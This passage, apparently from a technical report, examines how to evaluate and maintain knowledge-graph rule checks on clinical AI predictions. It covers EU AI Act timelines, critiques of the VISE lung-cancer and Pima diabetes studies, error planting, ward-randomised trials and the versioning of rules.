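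A rule trace is most useful when a clinician is deciding whether to disregard an output, because it gives a specific reason to do so. It is less useful for understanding the model's limitations. If the check contradicts many of a model's proposals for patients with kidney disease, staff may notice a weakness, but they still need results from tests of the model to know how large it is. Presenting the trace on screen as the model's own reasoning works against the duty to help people interpret the output correctly. A heading such as "Guideline check, separate from the model" would be more accurate than "Why the AI recommends this".

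Telling doctors about automation bias may not reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are easy to complete but may not show that oversight works, with experiments, which cost much more. A checklist could confirm that every prediction has a justification beside it, but only an experiment that includes wrong predictions could show whether doctors catch them.

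These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* places most medical devices that use AI in the second group.

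The Act's high-risk requirements may never apply to those devices in their present form. A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise the EU's device rules would exempt medical devices from them, although the Commission could introduce specific requirements later (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). In May 2026 the Council and Parliament declined to make this change through the law that postponed the deadlines (Gleiss Lutz, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*). But the separate proposal is still under consideration. Parliament's health committee has largely kept it (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

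Patients have a narrower right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people ask for the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and for AI's role in it, but only if the system is on the Annex III list. That list includes emergency triage systems but not most diagnostic software. If a triage nurse followed a rule from the graph, the hospital's answer should include that rule. The hospital would also have to explain what the model contributed, which the rule trace doesn't show.

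## Testing whether the check helps, and keeping it valid

Developers often test a check by comparing a model that uses a knowledge graph with one that doesn't. But adding a graph usually changes several other things, including the form of the data and the number of facts the model learns from. A better score may therefore come mostly from these changes rather than from the check.

### What produced the gain in the lung cancer system

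VISE, the lung cancer system with the nivolumab rule, predicts whether a patient will relapse. Purohit and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. A rule-mining program finds patterns in a graph of patients and uses them to predict missing facts, such as a patient's drug.
2. A SHACL program tests these predicted facts against four constraints on which drugs suit which mutations.
3. Another program rewrites the graph. A predicted drug that fails becomes "NoNivolumab", and positive and negative results for a mutation get separate relations.
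4. An embedding model, which represents each item and relation as a list of numbers, learns from the rewritten graph and ranks possible answers to "patient, has relapse, ?".

The researchers compared the full system with four simpler versions on three graphs. The table shows how often TransH, one of the four embedding models they tried, ranked the right answer first:

| Version | 29 patients | 203 patients | 319 patients |
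|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 42.2% | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Rewritten relations only | 71.1% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Original graph plus all mined predictions | 47.9% | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Original graph plus mined predictions that pass the constraints | 41.3% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Full system | 79.1% | 86.5% | 86.8% |

Rewriting the relations produced most of the gain without the check. On the middle graph, rewriting alone gained 31.0 percentage points over the original, and the full system gained 32.5. On the largest graph, rewriting alone did better than the full system.

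The clearest test of the constraints compares the version that uses all the mined predictions with the one that uses only those that pass. Dropping the failed predictions made no consistent difference. With the embedding model TransH, it raised the score on one graph and lowered it on two, while with RotatE it raised the score on two and lowered it on one. Nobody tested rewritten relations with unfiltered predictions, so the full system's last 1.5 points on the middle graph can't be credited to the constraints either.

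Rewriting the graph may help because it gives the model clearer information, but it may also make the test easier. In the rewritten graph, the relation "biomarkerEGFR_Positive" leads only to "EGFR_Positive", so a question that includes the relation reveals the answer. This wouldn't matter if every question were about relapse, as Purohit and colleagues describe the task. But the smallest graph has only 29 patients, and the scores for its original version fit a test of 45 questions (42.2% is 19 out of 45), so either some patients have several relapse entries or the test included other relations.

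The full system's scores on the same graph are consistent with a test of 48 questions, so the versions apparently weren't tested on the same set of questions. If so, rewriting alone got 32 of 45 right and the full system got 38 of 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The larger graphs probably add little evidence. The patient counts on Purohit and colleagues' data page are exact multiples of 29, which fits the earlier sign that these graphs contain copies of the same records. If they do, nearly every patient in the test data has a copy in the training data, and a model can score well by memorizing the copy.

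The same page describes the data as synthetic, so no doctor withheld nivolumab from these patients, although their records may imitate real prescribing. The smallest graph also has too few patients to include the 40 that supported the mined nivolumab rule, so that count must come from another version of the data.

Even a perfect test of VISE would not show whether the constraints can catch a wrong prediction, because the constraints govern the choice of drug and the prediction is about relapse. A patient can receive the right drug and still relapse. A check on the prediction would need knowledge about relapse itself, such as a rule that a patient whose latest biopsy confirms the cancer has returned can't be labelled "no relapse".

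*Toward Interpretable Hybrid AI* (Chudasama, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work. Its main results for VISE match those from the largest of the earlier graphs, so they don't independently confirm those earlier results. The researchers also tried two ordinary models that don't use embeddings. A decision tree found 99% of the relapses, and 83% of its relapse predictions were right. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, found 100% of the relapses, and 82% of its relapse predictions were right. Both models did poorly on patients who didn't relapse.

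A program that predicted "relapse" for everyone would also find 100% of relapses, and its share of correct predictions would equal the share of patients who relapsed. If 82% of the patients relapsed, the random forest did no better than this program. A test should include such a program as a baseline, because otherwise readers can mistake a high score for predictive ability.

The ordinary models' scores also can't be compared directly with the embedding models', because relapse has only two possible values, while the embedding models choose from a much longer list. On the original version of the smallest graph, RotatE ranked the right answer outside its top ten 44% of the time.

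### Measuring agreement with a protocol

If a clinic replaces a simple protocol with a more accurate model, some patients whom the protocol would have diagnosed correctly may now get a wrong answer. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), proposed a way to measure this. They used the records of 768 Pima women on which Lu and colleagues had tested their logical neural networks. The task was to predict which women would receive a diagnosis of diabetes within five years. Their protocol had two rules, which they took from earlier work by Kunapuli and colleagues:

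- If body mass index (BMI) is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126 mg/dL, predict diabetes.
- If BMI is at most 25 and glucose is at most 100 mg/dL, predict no diabetes.

The protocol is silent about everyone else, such as a woman with a BMI of 28.

The researchers trained one neural network in the usual way and another to follow the protocol where the protocol was right. Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the recorded answers. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of p, the usual loss is −log(p). For the second network, the researchers multiplied the loss by 2.5 whenever the protocol gave the correct answer. In those cases, a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 1.28 instead of 0.51, so training puts more weight on improving those predictions.

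They then measured how many of the protocol's correct answers each network kept:

relative accuracy = cases that both the protocol and the model get right ÷ cases that the protocol gets right

The table gives averages over 100 rounds of training and testing:

| | Usual training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Sensitivity | 0.599 | 0.689 |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 0.684 | 0.657 |
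| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |

Relative accuracy rose clearly while ordinary accuracy barely changed. This is unsurprising because the weighted training gave extra importance to the cases that relative accuracy counts. The result shows that the training worked as intended, but it isn't independent evidence that the second network is better for patients.

The other figures show the change more clearly. Of the 768 women, 268 developed diabetes. At the reported rates, the weighted network would find about 24 more of them and raise about 22 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile, since a false alarm usually leads only to another test. But the ordinary network could also find more cases if the researchers lowered the probability at which it predicts diabetes, which they didn't try.

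We can't tell whether the protocol made the network better at separating women with diabetes from those without it or only made it predict diabetes more often. An AUC calculated from probabilities would help, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But the reported AUCs equal the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of women without diabetes whom the network labels correctly), which happens when someone calculates the AUC from yes-or-no answers instead.

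Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge that relative accuracy leaves out patients for whom the protocol is wrong or silent. An invented example shows how much this can hide:

| | Patients | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol right | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Protocol wrong | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Protocol silent | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 76 |

Model B has a relative accuracy of 100%, compared with 90% for model A, but it makes correct predictions for fewer patients because it repeats nearly all of the protocol's mistakes. Reporting all the rows would show this.

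### A fasting cut-off applied to a two-hour test

The protocol itself contains a mistake that none of these scores reveals. The glucose values come from a test in which each woman drank a glucose solution and gave blood two hours later. Clinicians normally use the cut-off of 126 mg/dL for blood taken after a fast of at least eight hours. MSD Manuals' *Diagnostic Criteria for Diabetes Mellitus and Prediabetes* gives different ranges for the two tests:

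| | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Two-hour glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 100 | Below 140 |
| Prediabetes | 100–125 | 140–199 |
| Diabetes | 126 or above | 200 or above |

A woman with a BMI of 31 and a two-hour result of 130 has normal glucose, but the first rule predicts diabetes. The highest result in the dataset is 199, so none of the women reached the diabetic range on this test.

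The mismatch doesn't come from a recent change in the criteria. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network*, which uses the American Diabetes Association's 2025 criteria, reports that the thresholds for type 2 diabetes had not changed since 2016.

The rule may still help to predict diabetes, because the risk can rise with two-hour glucose even within the normal range. But relative accuracy then measures agreement with a rule that no clinic should use as written, which weakens the claim that the weighted network offers continuity with established care. Both tests report mg/dL, so a program that compared only the units would have missed the problem, and the rule needs to specify the kind of test too.

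The same mistake affects the study's measure of how closely a network's reasoning matches the protocol. The researchers extracted approximate rules from each network, divided every measurement at the thresholds in all the rules, and compared the rules interval by interval. Suppose a network's rule predicts diabetes when glucose is at least 140:

| Two-hour glucose | Meets the protocol's condition | Meets the network's condition | Match |
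|---|---|---|---|
| 67–100 | No | No | Yes |
| 100–126 | No | No | Yes |
| 126–140 | Yes | No | No |
| 140–199 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The similarity is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The network loses a point because it excludes results between 126 and 140, which are normal for this test. Each interval counts equally, however many patients fall into it. The researchers plan to address this weakness.

The rules extracted from the weighted network were closer to the protocol than those extracted from the ordinary network, for every number of rules tested. But the extracted rules only approximate the networks. They agreed with the networks' answers more than 85% of the time, so for some patients the rules being compared with the protocol give a different answer from the network's.

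### Comparing the model, the rules and the combination

Zhang and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for comparing systems built on biomedical knowledge graphs, so a hospital can't choose a check from published scores and has to run its own comparison. It should test every version on the same cases. Each patient's records, including copies, should all be in the training data or all be in the test data.

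| Compare | With | To find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and check | Model alone | Whether adding the check helps at all |
| Model and check | Rules alone | Whether the model adds anything to the rules |
| Model and check | Model given the same extra data, without the check | Whether the gain comes from the data |
| Review of flagged predictions | Review of the same number of randomly chosen predictions | Whether the rules find errors or a second look is enough |

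The rules alone will give no answer for many patients, so the hospital must decide in advance how to handle those patients, for example by giving them usual care. Otherwise the rules can look excellent because the score counts only the easy cases.

Detecting a small improvement also takes many cases. Suppose the check changes 30 decisions out of 1,000, making 20 right and 10 wrong, so accuracy rises by one percentage point. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about one time in ten. The hospital would need more cases before it could be confident that the check helps.

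The results should also include coverage. For each disease and patient group, the hospital should report how many predictions the graph supported, contradicted or did not address, and how many the program failed to translate. Without these numbers, a reader can't tell whether conflicts are rare because the predictions agree with the graph or because the check rarely has anything to compare.

### Planting known errors

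Serious errors may be too rare for an ordinary test to include enough of them. Testers can add some by changing correct predictions, for example by proposing amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy, multiplying a dose by ten, or replacing a diagnosis with a similar one. Someone who didn't write the rules should choose the changes, because the author of a rule tends to think of mistakes that the rule can catch.

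If the check catches all 50 planted errors of one kind, it could still miss about 6% of such errors. Planted errors may also be cruder than the model's own, so the test should include real mistakes from earlier use.

Such a test can give a misleadingly high positive predictive value because it contains so many errors. If half the predictions in the test are wrong, 92% of the flags raised by the check in the first section will be correct, compared with 20% when the same check runs on that section's better model.

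Testers should also plant errors in a copy of the graph that no clinician relies on. *Toward Interpretable Hybrid AI* contains a realistic example, in which Chudasama and colleagues describe a constraint against giving afatinib to patients with an EGFR mutation. This is backwards, because afatinib targets that mutation. Purohit and colleagues' earlier version of the constraint correctly rules the drug out for patients without the mutation. A program that enforced the reversed version would reject the drug for the patients most likely to benefit from it.

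| Error planted in the graph | Case that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| The afatinib constraint is reversed | The check contradicts afatinib for a patient with a suitable EGFR mutation |
| The link from amoxicillin to penicillin is missing | The check is silent about amoxicillin for an allergic patient |
| The eGFR limit for metformin is 20 instead of 30 | The check is silent about metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 27 |

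The test should measure how many planted errors the staff find and how long they take. Warnings are likely to lead them to the reversed constraint. The other two errors only make warnings disappear, so staff will probably miss them unless somebody reruns cases with known answers.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers of the graph find 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, and also find 12 real ones, the graph probably had about 15 real errors (12 ÷ 0.8), of which about three remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but they are often harder to find.

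### Agreement with doctors and effects on patients

Many tests compare a system's advice with what doctors decided. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Li and colleagues that uses a graph built from Chinese guidelines to recommend treatments for gastric cancer. In a study of past patients, its recommendations matched specialist teams' decisions 92.96% of the time.

High agreement with the specialist teams is a good sign, since frequent disagreement would need a convincing explanation. But the teams probably followed much the same guidelines that the developers built into the system, so high agreement may mainly show that the developers translated them correctly. Agreement also depends on how varied the treatments are. If 80% of patients receive the same treatment, a program that always recommends it will agree with the teams 80% of the time.

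The disagreements, about 7% of the decisions, are more informative. Independent specialists could review them without knowing which recommendation came from the system. Some of the agreements need review too, because the team and the system may share a mistake. Even then, as with the pneumonia records, nobody can observe what would have happened if a past patient had received a different treatment.

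To find out whether the check helps patients, a hospital has to use it and measure what happens. It can start by running the check without showing the results to doctors. The hospital can then count the warnings, and pharmacists can judge a sample of them without affecting treatment, though they would need a way to alert the doctor if they found a dangerous prescription.

The hospital can then introduce the check in some wards before others, choosing the order at random. Randomising whole wards is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who learns from a warning about one patient may treat the next patient differently even without a warning.

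Harm to patients is often too rare to measure in one hospital. If one prescription in 1,000 causes a serious reaction and the check halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 prescriptions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising by ward raises that number. A trial could be smaller if it counted dangerous prescriptions that reached a patient, because these are more common than serious reactions.

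The trial must also measure the harm the check causes. If a false contradiction delays an antibiotic for septic shock, the record may show only that the patient eventually received the right drug. Researchers should therefore track the time to treatment, the number of patients who went without a suitable drug, and the time doctors spent on warnings.

### Owners, expiry dates and versions

The results of a successful trial apply only to the versions of the model, rules and graph that the hospital tested. All three will change, and Zhang and colleagues report that studies combining several knowledge sources don't explicitly discuss how to keep the combined knowledge current.

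Every rule needs a named owner, who is responsible for comparing it with current guidance, and a deputy to take over when the owner leaves. If a hospital has 600 rules and each takes half an hour to review, an annual review takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

Each rule also needs an expiry date, which can follow the source's publication schedule. For example, the American Diabetes Association published its 2026 standards on 8 December 2025, according to ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025). The new edition no longer recommends that patients meet certain conditions before starting automated insulin delivery. A rule that still enforced those conditions would conflict with proposals that the standards now allow. The owner of a rule based on these standards should review it whenever a new edition appears, and sooner if there is an urgent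 safety notice.

Automatically switching off an expired rule could remove a warning that patients still need, but leaving it on could enforce outdated advice. A reasonable default is to remind the rule's owner a month before it expires and, if nobody responds, to replace any block with a warning that the rule is overdue for review. An allergy rule is an exception and keeps its block, because a missed allergy is dangerous and the underlying knowledge rarely changes.

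To find the rules affected by a change, the hospital has to know where each fact came from. *Lung-R1* (2026) merged several collections into a graph of lung diseases, keeping each fact's source and adding information about confidence in the fact. If a medical society withdraws a guideline, a program can use such records to list every fact that came from it. *Lung-R1* also used a language model both to add missing relations and to validate a sample of the graph. A hospital would need people to check such additions, since two language models can easily share a mistake.

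The hospital should also store every verdict with the versions of the model, graph, rules and translation program that produced it. When it discovers an error like the race adjustment in the kidney equation, it can find the patients whose verdicts depended on the error. It should also keep the previous version so that it can undo an update that goes wrong.

### Testing each change on old cases

Programs can test some changes to a graph automatically. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a system that does this for a graph about models that simulate how atoms interact. A language model extracts facts from papers, and a program checks the result against SHACL constraints. In one case, the program found an entry for a training run that didn't name its dataset, and the language model corrected the entry. The system repeats the checks and corrections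 until the program finds no new problems.

The same method could find medical rules that lack a source or an expiry date. But a constraint that requires a source will also accept the wrong source. A language model that keeps editing an entry until it passes may fill the gap with something plausible but wrong, so a person should confirm any medical detail the model adds.

To catch errors in medical content, a hospital needs a collection of old cases with agreed answers. The collection should include common cases, exceptions, missing test results, values on either side of every limit, and every serious mistake staff have found. After each change, a program reruns all the cases and lists the verdicts that differ.

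The metformin rule, which lacked the advice for an eGFR between 30 and 45, shows why this is useful. The correct update adds a second rule that applies only to new prescriptions. A hurried editor might instead change the limit in the first rule from 30 to 45:

| Case | Original rule | Correct update | Hurried update |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR 27, starting metformin | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
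| eGFR 38, starting metformin | Silent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| eGFR 38, already taking metformin | Silent | Silent | Contradicted |
| eGFR 52, starting metformin | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Both updates fix the problem the pharmacist reported. Only the third case shows that the hurried version would also produce advice to doctors to stop the drug in patients who already take it. According to US prescribing information, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing the drug in those patients.

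The program should rerun the cases whenever the rules, the model, the translation program or the shared vocabularies change. Even rewording a question to a language model can change the verdicts, as it did for the mental-health chatbot.

The agreed answers can go out of date too. A case from 2005 might record tight glucose control in intensive care as correct, but the current rule should reject that answer. Each answer therefore needs a date and a source. If a case's verdict changes, the rule's owner should review the case before deciding whether the rule or the old answer is wrong.

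Stored cases can't reveal every problem in daily use. If a ward changes its record software and the allergy field moves, the check may stop receiving allergy data while every stored case still passes. A weekly count of verdicts could reveal this. If a hospital usually sees about 40 allergy conflicts a week and then sees three, someone should look for a broken connection before assuming that prescribing has improved.
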